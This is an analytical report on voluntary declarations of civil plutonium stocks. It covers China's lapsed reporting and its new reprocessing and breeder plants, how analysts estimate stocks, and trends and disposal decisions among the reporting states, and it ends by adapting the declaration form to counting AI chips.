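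China has gone so long without making a declaration that a deliberate decision is much more likely than an oversight. Reluctance to disclose the output of new plants best fits both the timing and China's conduct on enrichment, but China could have that reluctance whether its purpose was civil or military. Zhang believes the enrichment expansion is probably serving both purposes. If China resumed its declarations, they would show how much plutonium it was prepared to call civil, and outsiders would still have to estimate how much its plants had produced.

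## What can be known about China's stock, and how governments responded

When China declared 40.9 kg of civil plutonium for the end of 2016, its only source was a small pilot plant. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) has since built reprocessing plants that could separate that amount in about a week. It has announced little about them, so most of what outsiders know comes from satellite images, equipment tenders and Chinese industry sources.

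### What China has built

The pilot plant is at the Jiuquan nuclear complex in the north-western province of Gansu. CNNC's newer plants are at Jinta, also in Gansu. *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CNNC has finished two "demonstration" plants there to reprocess spent fuel from ordinary power reactors, and is building a third. Jinta also has a MOX fuel factory. Two CFR-600 breeder reactors are at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian province.

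| Facility | Design capacity | Construction began | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot reprocessing plant | 50 tonnes of spent fuel a year | Before 2010 | Operating since about 2010, with early technical trouble |
| First demonstration plant | 200 tonnes a year | 2015 | Probably operating |
| Second demonstration plant | 200 tonnes a year | 2019 or 2020 | Main buildings complete, may be operating |
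| Third demonstration plant | Probably 200 tonnes a year | 2023 | Under construction |
| MOX plant | 20 tonnes of fuel a year | 2018 | Complete by November 2024, operation unconfirmed |
| First CFR-600 | 600 megawatts of electricity | 2017 | Trial operation from mid-2023, on the grid since early 2024 |
| Second CFR-600 | 600 megawatts of electricity | December 2020 | Probably in trial operation since autumn 2026 |

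There is no public evidence that the IAEA inspects any of these facilities. The types of facility China says it has offered for inspection include power reactors, which may include the breeders, but not reprocessing plants. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts none of China's plutonium as under international safeguards or monitoring.

### How outsiders tell what is running

Analysts usually need more than satellite images to work out what a building is for. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, which uses the Xiapu reactors as its example, therefore recommends that analysts establish the context first, before collecting any images.

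Zhang (2024) identified the third demonstration plant from tenders and satellite images. In January 2023 a tender invited bids for heat-exchange equipment for a reprocessing "Project III", and another tender covered its liquid-waste tanks. Satellite images showed builders clearing new ground at Jinta in the same months and putting up a large processing building by May 2024. For the MOX plant, Zhang compared the images with a diagram that a CNNC subsidiary had posted in 2018 and found every building in place. The method can go wrong, as it did in 2021, when Zhang put the second reprocessing plant in the wrong part of the site, an error he corrected in 2024.

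Analysts look for steam to tell whether a finished plant is running. Reprocessing needs heat, and Jinta has a gas-fired steam plant with six tall stacks. Zhang saw plumes above the stacks in images from November 2024 and January 2026. The plumes and Chinese accounts suggested that the first demonstration plant had started by mid-2025, perhaps as early as late 2024. Kobayashi (2026), in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Satellite Image Analysis*, reports regular steam only since January 2026. The two analysts disagree more about the second plant. Zhang thinks it may already be operating, while Kobayashi expects it to be ready by the early 2030s.

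Steam plumes are ambiguous evidence of reprocessing. They are hard to see in warm weather, so a summer image without a visible plume does not mean that the plant is idle. Operators can also run boilers while testing equipment, before they have dissolved any spent fuel. Even when the plant is reprocessing, the plumes do not show how much fuel it has treated.

Thermal images have similar limits. VERTIC, a research organisation that specialises in verification, analysed images of Xiapu from October 2026 and found them consistent with the second breeder operating. But the two reactors discharge their cooling water through one outlet, so, as Zhang points out, the water's temperature cannot show which is running.

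Most analysts think the old military reactor at Guangyuan, in Sichuan province, stopped making weapons plutonium by about 1990. But the Institute for Science and International Security found heat at the reactor in all 19 of the autumn and winter images it examined from 2014 to 2024. The reactor may have been running, or the heat may have come from radioactive graphite left in the core or from work to dismantle the reactor.

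### From plant capacity to a stock

Once analysts have a likely starting date, they can estimate the plutonium a plant has separated:

**Plutonium separated = annual capacity × load factor × years of operation × plutonium content of the fuel**

The load factor is the share of its capacity that the plant uses. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a plant that treats 200 tonnes a year at full capacity separates 200 × 0.01 = 2 tonnes of plutonium a year, or 250 significant quantities. At a steady rate, it would separate 40.9 kg in seven and a half days.

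The starting date and load factor of the first demonstration plant are both uncertain, so the table shows how many tonnes of plutonium the plant would have separated by the end of 2026 for different values of each. The starting dates cover the range that Zhang and Kobayashi suggest, and the load factors are illustrative.

| Start of operation | 100% load | 50% load | 10% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of 2025 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
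| Mid-2025 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Beginning of 2026 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest. The plutonium content matters much less, since using 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent would lower every figure by a tenth.

The pilot plant has had longer to build up a stock. Its capacity of 50 tonnes a year corresponds to 500 kg of plutonium a year. Zhang estimates that China may have accumulated 4 to 5 tonnes by 2026, citing a conference report that the plant reached this capacity in 2017. That would be roughly 100 to 120 times the last declared stock. Kobayashi dates stable operation from about 2019. This later start would reduce the total by about a tonne, even if the plant had run at full capacity since then.

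The pilot plant's early record is a reason to be cautious about both estimates. At full operation, the plant would have produced 3 tonnes of plutonium between the end of 2010 and the end of 2016, but China's declared stock rose by 27.1 kg, less than 1 per cent of that. An estimate based on the plant's capacity would have overstated the 2016 stock more than seventyfold. Outsiders can make this comparison only because China was still publishing its figures at the time.

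If the pilot plant has run at full capacity since the beginning of 2017 and the first demonstration plant since the beginning of 2025, they will have separated 9 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 2026, about 220 times the last declared stock. If they started on the later dates and ran at 10 per cent of capacity, the total would be 0.6 tonnes, about 15 times that stock. The true figure could be above this range if the second demonstration plant has added to the stock, or below it if the first started as badly as the pilot plant.

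China has probably used little of this plutonium. Russia supplied highly enriched uranium for the first breeder's initial core, and an industry source told Zhang that the second is using Russian uranium too. A single Annex B would replace a range of more than 8 tonnes with a figure accurate to within 200 kg, if China reported honestly and had classed the plutonium as civil.

### A source of weapons or of reactor fuel

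Most of the plutonium in these estimates is reactor-grade. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks China is unlikely to put it in warheads because that would significantly affect their design and reliability. American officials worry more about plutonium from the breeders' blanket, a layer of uranium around the core that captures escaping neutrons. If operators remove the blanket after a short irradiation, its plutonium is purer than ordinary weapon-grade material.

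China has not published the blanket's expected output, so the institute estimated it from two foreign breeders. France designed its Superphénix reactor, which was twice as powerful as a CFR-600, to make 330 kg of this plutonium a year. Halving that gives 165 kg. An expert scaling up from Japan's smaller Monju reactor estimated 130 kg. Both figures assume that the CFR-600 runs at full power as planned.

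Two reactors would therefore make 260 to 330 kg a year, or 2.6 to 3.3 tonnes in a decade. At 2 to 6 kg per warhead, that would be enough for 433 to 1,650 warheads. China could increase the supply by blending in lower-grade plutonium. Mixing 100 kg of plutonium that is 97 per cent plutonium-239 with 75 kg that is 90 per cent would give 175 kg at 94 per cent, which the institute counts as weapon-grade.

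China would still have to reprocess the blanket. The institute estimates that the part of the blanket around the sides of one reactor's core holds more than 30 tonnes of uranium oxide, and that the pilot plant could reprocess it in separate campaigns. Outsiders could not tell from a reprocessing plant's steam whether the plant was treating blanket material or ordinary spent fuel.

The US Department of Defense concluded in its 2023 report on China's military that China would probably use its breeders and reprocessing plants to make plutonium for weapons, according to The Washington Times (2024). John Plumb, then an assistant secretary of defense, told a congressional subcommittee that "breeder reactors are for plutonium, and plutonium is for weapons". Plumb's claim is wrong as a general rule, since Japan and Germany built breeders without having weapons programmes. The department made a better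 argument in its report, noting that China had called the CFR-600 a "national defense investment project" subject to the rules for military nuclear facilities.

The department's December 2025 report says that the breeders "will reestablish China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium", according to Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. This claim is about capability, and it does not necessarily mean that the department had changed its mind about China's intentions, because the new report focused on recent information and left out many older assessments.

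It is unclear whether China needs the plutonium for 1,000 warheads, but the case for new production is much stronger at 1,500. The Institute for Science and International Security averaged most of the published estimates of China's military stock to get 3.35 tonnes, and assumed that 20 to 30 per cent would be in reserve or in processing. That would leave 1.5 to 1.8 kg for each of 1,500 warheads, which the institute considers low. Korda notes that the department's annual reports have not repeated the projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035 since 2022, although Plumb repeated it in a speech in October 2023. In its latest report, the department still expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

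The civil explanation is also plausible. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig told The Japan Times (2023) that the breeder programme could well be "purely civilian". China had 60 power reactors by May 2026 and has long planned to recycle their plutonium in case uranium becomes scarce. According to some Chinese accounts, the extra reprocessing plants are also meant to relieve crowded spent-fuel stores at power stations.

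Zhang estimates that a CFR-600 running on MOX would need about 5.5 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 1 tonne of plutonium. One demonstration plant at full capacity could therefore supply both breeders. Each breeder would also need plutonium for its first MOX core. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that a full core holds about 12 tonnes of fuel, of which 20 to 30 per cent, or 2.4 to 3.6 tonnes, is plutonium. A stock of 4 to 5 tonnes would not be excessive if China planned to load both reactors soon.

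China could separate plutonium before its breeders are ready to use it. The institute reports that China plans to use plutonium fuel regularly in its breeders by the mid-2030s. At full capacity, three demonstration plants would separate 6 tonnes a year, three times what the two breeders would need even if both were already running on MOX. Zhang expects China to accumulate several times as much civil plutonium as it has in its military stock. Even a purely civil programme could therefore produce a very large surplus, as the British and Japanese programmes did.

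Russia's supply terms are the main legal obstacle to military use. Under Article 8 of a 2018 agreement, China may not use Russian nuclear material, equipment or technology, or anything produced with them, for "any military purpose". This covers blanket plutonium from the first breeder. The Institute for Science and International Security objects that the agreement mentions only one demonstration reactor and that Russia, which depends on Chinese trade during its war in Ukraine, might not enforce the agreement. If the second breeder uses Russian fuel, Russia's export regulations should also forbid military use of the plutonium it produces, but Russia might not enforce those either.

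China's estimated arsenal grew from 350 to 500 warheads between 2022 and 2024, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials' estimate of its military plutonium stayed at 2.9 tonnes. These figures are consistent because the panel's estimate includes plutonium in warheads, so building a warhead from existing stock leaves the total unchanged. The panel starts from an estimated 3.2 tonnes produced and subtracts only what China used in nuclear tests or lost in production. Kobayashi (2025), in *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings*, saw a mismatch between the two figures and suggested that China might already have diverted civil plutonium, though delays in the data and the margin of error might also explain it.

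Ford and Thomas Countryman, both former US assistant secretaries of state and critics of the programme, warned in 2021 that the two breeders could give China another 1,440 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. At the institute's production rates, both reactors would have to run at full power for about four and a half to five and a half years to produce that much. They wrote that there was no evidence China intended to divert the plutonium, but they worried that it could change its mind once it had the material. Both reactors now appear to be running, which makes it more credible that China could produce this much, but the evidence since 2021 has not shown what China will do with the plutonium.

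### What other governments asked China to do

In November 2022, before the first breeder started, Richard Johnson, a US deputy assistant secretary of defense, said publicly that the United States was very concerned about the two breeders and the reprocessing plants, according to The Asia Business Daily.

The clearest collective request came in April 2023 from the non-proliferation directors of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. They reaffirmed that it was important for all participants in the 1997 guidelines, "including the PRC", to report their plutonium every year "in a verifiable manner", and promised to pursue this with other partners and the IAEA (G7, 2023). They also expressed deep concern that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states without a declared moratorium on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons.

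The word "verifiable" went beyond the guidelines, which do not provide for anyone to check a declaration. The directors did not explain who would check declarations or how. If they meant international inspection, Britain and the United States did not meet that standard themselves. The United States then sent no declaration for the end of 2023.

The directors' August 2025 statement, G7 (2025), does not mention the guidelines or civil plutonium. It criticises China's build-up of nuclear weapons for lacking transparency and calls for openness about nuclear forces. The governments may not have dropped their request, since the later statement covers fewer subjects in detail. But China faced no renewed collective call to report in the year when its first demonstration plant was probably starting up.

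Japan continued to raise the matter. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026, the Chinese ambassador Shen Jian criticised the imbalance between Japan's production and use of sensitive nuclear material, but did not mention China's own missing declarations (Shen 2026, *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*). Japan's representative responded the next day, rejecting claims in a working paper by "a certain country" and saying that the same state had stopped implementing the guidelines in 2017, "causing a serious lack of transparency" (Kitano 2026, *Statement delivered by H.E. Ambassador KITANO Mitsuru*). Kitano did not name China. No public Chinese answer to this criticism is known.

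These requests had not led to a new Chinese declaration by early December 2026, and there is no sign that they slowed construction. None of the statements included a consequence for continued silence. Private diplomacy may have gone further, but it has had no visible result either.

Some governments have other ways to ask China about its plutonium. A 2015 nuclear cooperation agreement requires the United States and China to exchange information every year about nuclear material produced with American technology. China may store separated plutonium from that material only at sites both governments have agreed on. The Institute for Science and International Security suggests that the United States and France, whose companies supplied reactors or designs to China, could ask for assurances that plutonium from those reactors will not fuel a breeder reactor used for weapons. Such requests would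 cover only part of China's stock, and the answers might stay confidential.

Kobayashi proposes that Japan seek support from developing countries planning to introduce nuclear power, so that the demand does not come only from China's rivals. He also suggests using the regular meetings of Chinese, Japanese and South Korean nuclear regulators, which have continued despite poor political relations. Those meetings are about reactor safety, so China would first have to agree to discuss plutonium there.

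## Whether publication has changed stocks or policy

Public requests to China had no visible effect, so the countries that kept reporting are a better test of the guidelines. Outsiders can use the record to check whether the guidelines met two of their aims, which were to help the public understand how governments manage plutonium and to have governments consider the importance of balancing supply and demand "as soon as practical".

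### The declared stock since 1996

The table adds up lines 1 to 4 of the declarations, in tonnes, so it counts plutonium by location rather than by owner. The figures up to 2008 come from tables by the Institute for Science and International Security. Those for 2016, 2021 and 2024 come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, with the 2021 figures taken from its *2021 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to the IAEA* (2023) and the 2024 figures from its latest summary.

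| End of year | United Kingdom | France | Russia | Japan | Four other states | Total without US | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 54.8 | 65.4 | 28.1 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 161.0 | 45.0 |
| 2003 | 96.2 | 78.6 | 38.5 | 5.4 | 16.0 | 234.7 | 45.0 |
| 2008 | 109.0 | 83.8 | 46.5 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 255.9 | 53.9 |
| 2016 | 133.5 | 81.7 | 57.2 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 282.8 | 49.4 |
| 2021 | 140.6 | 99.9 | 63.5 | 9.3 | Under 0.1 | 313.3 | 49.4 |
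| 2024 | 140.9 | 113.7 | 66.1 | 8.6 | Under 0.1 | 329.3 | 49.4 |

The series has gaps, but they don't change the trend. Russia's first figure is for July 1996, and neither Russia nor China declared anything for 1997. Belgium had not reported for 2008 when the institute compiled its tables, so the institute assumed 1.4 tonnes. China's figures have been missing since 2017. If its pilot plant had run at full capacity from then on, it would have added about 4 tonnes by the end of 2024, or 1 per cent of the total.

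The United States has its own column because most of its entry is surplus military plutonium. That entry rose by 9 tonnes in 2007, almost certainly because the government designated more military plutonium as surplus. Including it would make 2007 look like a year of rapid civil growth.

Excluding the United States, the declared stock slightly more than doubled, growing by 168 tonnes. The three countries with large reprocessing programmes, Britain, France and Russia, added 86, 48 and 38 tonnes respectively, while the combined stock of the four smaller holders fell. In *Cap and Eliminate Civil Stockpiles of Separated Plutonium* (2023), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that ranks countries on nuclear security, also attributes the biggest increases to commercial reprocessing.

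Growth in civil plutonium stocks slowed, then picked up somewhat after 2016. Blix's figures for 1996 implied that the world separated 14 tonnes more plutonium than it used that year. The declared stock outside the United States grew by an average of 10.5 tonnes a year up to 2003, 3.7 tonnes a year from then to 2016, and 5.8 tonnes a year since. Most of the early growth was in Britain, whose stock stopped growing after it closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022. France accounted for most of the acceleration after 2016.

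### Supply and demand in each country

The French total understates how far supply has exceeded demand, because foreign customers' plutonium has been leaving the country or changing owners. At the end of 1996, foreign customers owned 30 of the 65.4 tonnes in France, and France owned the other 35.4 tonnes. It now owns 99.25 tonnes. The French-owned stock grew by 30 tonnes in the 20 years to 2016 and by another 34 tonnes in the next eight.

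The annual increase has shrunk since 2022. It was 5.4 tonnes in 2021 and 7 tonnes in 2022, according to IPFM's *2022 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to the IAEA* (2024), then 4.4 tonnes in 2023 and 3 tonnes in 2024. Between 2008 and 2023, product stores gained about 14 tonnes and finished products 12.5 tonnes. Some of the finished products may be working stock, which Annex B does not show separately.

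Russia's stock rose by 1.2 tonnes in 2024, close to its average annual increase since 2016. Unlike Britain, Russia has breeder reactors that use plutonium. It was supposed to fuel them with surplus weapon-grade plutonium under a 2010 agreement with the United States, but it suspended the agreement in 2016 and has used civil plutonium instead, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. This slows the growth of Russia's declared stock but leaves the weapons plutonium in place, so a better civil balance can mean less disarmament.

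Britain has stopped adding to its stock but has no use for it. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland come closest to meeting the aim. Germany's stock peaked at 12.5 tonnes in 2003, nearly all of it in finished fuel, and has been zero for five years. These countries gave up recycling plutonium, so they did not have to balance a continuing supply with demand.

### Japan's limit on its stock

Japan went further than the guidelines by setting itself a ceiling. Its plutonium holdings grew from 20.1 tonnes at the end of 1996 to 47.3 tonnes at the end of 2017, mainly because British and French plants had been reprocessing its fuel. In the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The Basic Principles on Japan's Utilization of Plutonium* (July 2018), it promised to reduce the stockpile and not let it "increase from the current level". The government would approve only as much reprocessing as reactors needed for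 fuel, and utilities would work together to reduce the stock overseas and publish annual plans for using their plutonium.

The Associated Press (2018) described the change as an apparent response to growing pressure from the United States, which was trying to get North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Japan had long promised not to hold plutonium without a planned use, but few of the reactors that could burn it had restarted after Fukushima.

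Publication probably helped, because anyone could compare Japan's promise with its stock. Without the published total of 47.3 tonnes, outsiders also would not have known what "the current level" meant in the new commitment. But American pressure better explains the timing, since Japan had been publishing figures since 1994 and its stock had more than doubled before it accepted a limit.

Since then the stock has fallen by 2.9 tonnes, to 44.4. More than half of that decrease came in 2018, too soon for a policy announced at the end of July to explain much of it. The stock then rose from 45.5 to 46.1 tonnes in 2020 because Japan's holding in Britain grew by 625 kg, according to IPFM's *2020 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to the IAEA* (2021). Figures compiled by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025) show a decrease of 1,644 kg over the next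 four years. Irradiation in reactors accounts for 1,458 kg of this, and decay and accounting changes account for the rest.

Japan has not yet had to restrain its own reprocessing to stay under the ceiling. In 2018 it expected to complete its large plant at Rokkasho by 2021, but the plant is now due to start recovering plutonium in the financial year that begins in April 2027. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects the stock to fall to 43.6 tonnes by March 2028 and then rise to as much as 45 tonnes a year later, because Rokkasho could separate 1.4 tonnes in that year and no utility plans to use any. Even at 45 tonnes, the stock would be 2.3 tonnes below the 2018 level.

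The ceiling will be harder to keep after that. Operators told the commission that plutonium from Rokkasho will take about four years to reach a power station as fuel. If the plant separates 1.4 tonnes a year, about 5.6 tonnes will be in the pipeline at any time. The forecast of 45 tonnes already includes 2 tonnes of that. The other 3.6 tonnes would take the stock over the ceiling unless reactors used at least 1.3 tonnes of older plutonium in the meantime, which is feasible. At Rokkasho's design rate of 8 tonnes a year, the pipeline would hold about 32 tonnes, so Japan can stay under the ceiling only if it runs the plant far below capacity or finds many more reactors to take the fuel.

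Suzuki and Takubo (2018) anticipated this problem in *Japan's new policy on its plutonium stockpile*. They welcomed the policy but pointed out that, although the government could limit how much plutonium Rokkasho separated, it had no legal power to control how fast utilities used it. The four reactors then able to burn MOX could together use about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year. The policy also called for a minimum working stock without defining the minimum, a weakness it shares with the guidelines.

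### British and American decisions on disposal

In January 2025 the British government decided to immobilise the plutonium it owns, which means turning it into a solid waste form suitable for burial. Since 2011 it had preferred to make the plutonium into MOX fuel. According to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025), the government chose immobilisation because indefinite storage would leave later generations with security risks and "proliferation sensitivities", and because the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns the Sellafield site where Britain keeps the plutonium, had found that immobilisation was the fastest and most reliable way to put it beyond reach.

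Britain seems to have made the decision for practical reasons. In an answer that May (Parallel Parliament, *Plutonium*, 2025), the government noted that Britain had closed its MOX plant in 2011 and that no British reactor project used plutonium fuel. Ministers did not mention the declarations or any request from an ally. By then Britain had been publishing its total for nearly 40 years, so publication alone had not forced a decision.

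The published figure did enter the debate, but it was used to question disposal. In a parliamentary question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Sellafield* (2025), the questioner asked why the government would dispose of 140 tonnes of plutonium instead of using it for energy or selling it. The questioner used the total for all plutonium in Britain, including 24.1 tonnes belonging to other countries, which the disposal decision does not cover. Someone who sees plutonium as an asset can use a large declared stock to argue for recycling it.

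The decision will take a long time to affect Britain's declarations. By December 2025 the authority had converted the first of about 400 cans of plutonium residue, according to IPFM's *A step toward the disposition of UK civilian plutonium* (2025). The government expects the main construction programme to begin around the end of the decade.

The United States moved in the opposite direction. It had been mixing surplus plutonium with other material and burying it in New Mexico. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the government to stop doing this, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to set up a programme to use the plutonium as fuel. The Department of Energy is negotiating with five companies over nearly 20 tonnes (US Department of Energy, 2026). It presents the change as a way to increase the domestic fuel supply and turn a multi-billion-dollar liability into an asset,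 with the companies paying for the processing plants.

The department did not cite slow disposal when it announced the negotiations, although American declarations could have supported that complaint. They show that the plutonium in waste rose from 4.5 tonnes in 2021 to 5.3 tonnes in 2024, and at that rate disposing of 20 tonnes would take about 75 years. Cost and energy policy are enough to explain the decision.

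Senator Edward Markey urged Trump to cancel the plan, which would give companies enough plutonium for about 2,000 bombs, according to Alaska Native News' *Markey Demands Trump Cancel Plan to Give Private Companies Enough Plutonium* (2026). The bomb figure refers to the plutonium on offer, an amount the government had announced separately from its declarations. *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) reported that experts considered the plan risky and that the United States had no reactors of the type that use mixed-oxide fuel.

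The guidelines allow both peaceful use and permanent disposal, so Britain and the United States can both claim to be following them. A government can also leave surplus military plutonium undeclared and put it back into weapons. France never declared any such plutonium, and now says it will make new warheads as necessary from material released when it cut its arsenal in the 1990s.

### China's use of Japan's figure

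A declared figure can also help a government's rivals. In June 2026 Senior Colonel Zhang Xiaogang, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, accused Japan of stockpiling far more plutonium than its civil sector needed. He said Japan held about 44.4 tonnes "at home and abroad" and claimed that it could quickly make a large number of warheads, according to China Military Online's *Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons has become a real threat* (2026).

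His colleague Jiang Bin repeated the figure on 30 July, after Japan's defence minister had called for a taboo-free discussion of nuclear weapons policy. In Xinhua's *China says Japan's nuclear ambition is "red line that should never be crossed"* (2026), Jiang cited the stock as part of a long-standing capability for "rapid nuclear breakout". By then, China had not published a figure for its own stock in almost nine years.

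Japan's total is a poor measure of how much plutonium it could quickly turn into weapons. More than three-quarters was in Britain and France, where Japan could not simply seize it, and the rest was under IAEA safeguards. But the plutonium in Japan amounted to more than 1,200 significant quantities, so the capability the Chinese spokesmen described was real, though they exaggerated it.

In October Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, claimed that Japan could in theory make thousands of warheads within a few dozen days, according to the Russian news site Vesti. The IAEA estimates that a state that already has every plant it needs would take one to three weeks to convert plutonium oxide into the parts for only one device.

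The episode shows why a government might prefer not to report. China criticised Japan using a figure that Japan had declared, while Japan's representative could criticise China only for not declaring one. The disadvantage of reporting is greatest for a state whose stock is growing and whose rivals are looking for evidence of a weapons programme. China's last declaration gave critics very little to use, but a declaration of several tonnes would give them much more.

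Withholding figures can also hurt a country. Lacking a Chinese figure, some foreign analysts have published estimates that assume China's plants run at full capacity. Japan would gain even less by withholding its figures, because Britain and France report most of the Japanese plutonium they hold as foreign-owned, and inspectors would still see Japan's accounts. If Japan stopped publishing, China could keep citing Japan's last figure and also accuse Japan of hiding something.

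According to JAIF, the Japanese government publishes its plutonium figures to make its use of the material more transparent and to gain understanding at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office's *The Status Report of Plutonium Management in Japan* (2019) includes the figures and states that all nuclear material in Japan is under IAEA safeguards. Inspection provides assurance that the plutonium stays in peaceful use, and publication shows how much there is to inspect. Publishing the figures also gave Japan the standing to criticise China's silence at the May conference.

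### States outside the scheme

No state has joined the original nine, although the Institute for Science and International Security called for universal membership in the scheme's first years. Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden had contracted for reprocessing abroad, but their reasons to join have weakened as their stocks have shrunk or changed owner. Sweden and Italy have sent plutonium to the United States, according to IPFM. Some Italian plutonium in Britain is also changing owner, and a UK minister promised in a statement to Parliament to update the British figures accordingly.

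India matters more because it reprocesses its own fuel. Its estimated 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium is more than Japan held at home at the end of 2024, and almost none of it is under IAEA safeguards. India uses this plutonium to fuel its first breeder reactor while continuing to produce plutonium for weapons. To make a declaration, the Indian government would therefore have to say which plutonium it considered civil, and it would get nothing in return under the guidelines.

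### Whether regular figures restrain or normalise

The guidelines were more successful at informing outsiders. In 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that they had "unquestionably increased the transparency of civil plutonium stocks". The declarations were still incomplete. The institute thought Germany and Switzerland did not know how much plutonium their utilities held overseas. From 2006 Japan reported only the fissile part of its overseas stock, so the institute had to estimate the total.

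Critics of plutonium use have relied on the published figures. NTI calculated that France's inventory grew by 21.8 tonnes between 2013 and 2021, enough for 2,725 weapons, and used such figures to call for a cap on all national stocks. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center turns Japan's reports into tables that show how little plutonium reactors have used. Takubo's discovery of the missing Genkai fuel also depended on detailed Japanese figures.

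The opposing argument is that annual reports made the build-up look normal. Annex B compares each total only with the previous year's, so France's increase of 3 tonnes in 2024 appears as a rise of less than 3 per cent, although the French-owned stock has nearly tripled since 1996. The form does not require a government to explain an increase, and a government whose stock doubles can still be a model participant if it reports on time every year.

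The evidence that publication enabled criticism is stronger, because there are documented cases. Normalisation is harder to test because nobody knows what governments would have done without the reports. Stocks also grew fastest in the first seven years, when Britain and France were working through reprocessing programmes begun before 1997, so the growth cannot be blamed on the declarations.

Highly enriched uranium offers a rough comparison, and publishing the figures evidently did not determine whether stocks rose or fell. Britain and France both voluntarily declare their civil stocks each year. From the end of 2016 to the end of 2024, the British stock fell from 1,370 to 637 kg, while the French stock rose from 4,806 to 5,363 kg.

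The guidelines could have made growth in stocks harder to ignore by requiring governments to publish, with each year's stock, how much plutonium they expected to separate and use over the next few years. Japanese utilities and the operator of Rokkasho already publish such plans, which is how outsiders know more than two years in advance that Japan's stock may start rising again by March 2029.

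## What a declaration of AI compute would have to count

If governments wanted to limit advanced AI, chips would be the best thing to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compared the resources that go into large AI systems and found that only compute was both fairly specific to large-scale AI and physically large. Training data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses. A regulator can therefore count chips without interfering with most unrelated activity.

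Baker and colleagues argue that rival states may refuse to restrain their AI development if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. Declarations would give them a starting point for checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Seven include a register of where chips are, and five include reports on how owners use them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to bring most existing chips under control by declaring them when they join an agreement.

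One of the eight is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Within 120 days, each party would give an international technical body a register of every cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and the party would update it at least every 90 days. Parties would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

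Some researchers want states to report how AI chips are used. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes scheduled reports, modelled on the IAEA's work, that would include the total computation used for training. Ownership is simpler to declare, reveals less about a company's research, and would be enough for some agreements. Baker and colleagues say a verifier would need only declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters to check a cap on the compute a state owns.

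In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests that allied governments that track chips could also share "limited, aggregated information" about the data centres and cloud computing jobs in their jurisdictions. This is the nearest thing to a voluntary national declaration, but Belfield presents it as a step towards a binding agreement among allies, not as a public report.

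Talks between the United States and China have been about subjects other than declaring compute. In September 2026 the United States proposed an AI incident alert system that left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models, not on stocks of chips. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) include infrastructure among three approaches to verification, but think that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements need more research and testing.

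These researchers usually choose safeguards as their nuclear precedent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as a "widely invoked reference point". Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) also starts from the declarations states make under safeguards. For their chip register, Scher and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

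No published proposal for declaring compute appears to draw on the 1997 plutonium guidelines. They are a useful comparison because, unlike safeguards declarations, which are compulsory, detailed and confidential, plutonium declarations are voluntary, brief and public. Governments could start declaring compute in the same way without a treaty or an inspectorate, though readers would learn much less than from the register that Scher and colleagues want.

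### The plutonium form adapted to chips

Annex B, the form for separated plutonium, covers the material from the reprocessing plant to the reactor. A similar form could cover chips from the factory to a working data centre.

| Entry | Plutonium | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | In product stores at reprocessing plants | Finished chips in storage |
| Line 2 | In manufacture or unfinished products | Chips being installed and tested |
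| Line 3 | In unirradiated fuel and other finished products | Chips in operation |
| Line 4 | Held elsewhere | Chips held elsewhere, including retired ones |
| Note (i) | Foreign-owned plutonium in the country | Foreign-owned chips in the country |
| Note (ii) | The country's plutonium abroad | The country's chips abroad |
| Note (iii) | Plutonium in international shipment | Chips in international shipment |
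| Note (iv) | No equivalent | Capacity rented across borders |

Line 3 is the biggest change from Annex B. Plutonium leaves Annex B once a reactor has irradiated it, but chips in operation have to stay on the form because readers most want to know about them. Keeping them there would also prevent errors like Japan's omission of the fuel in the idle Genkai reactor. If officials disagreed about whether a new cluster was operating yet, its chips might appear on the wrong line, but the total would be the same.

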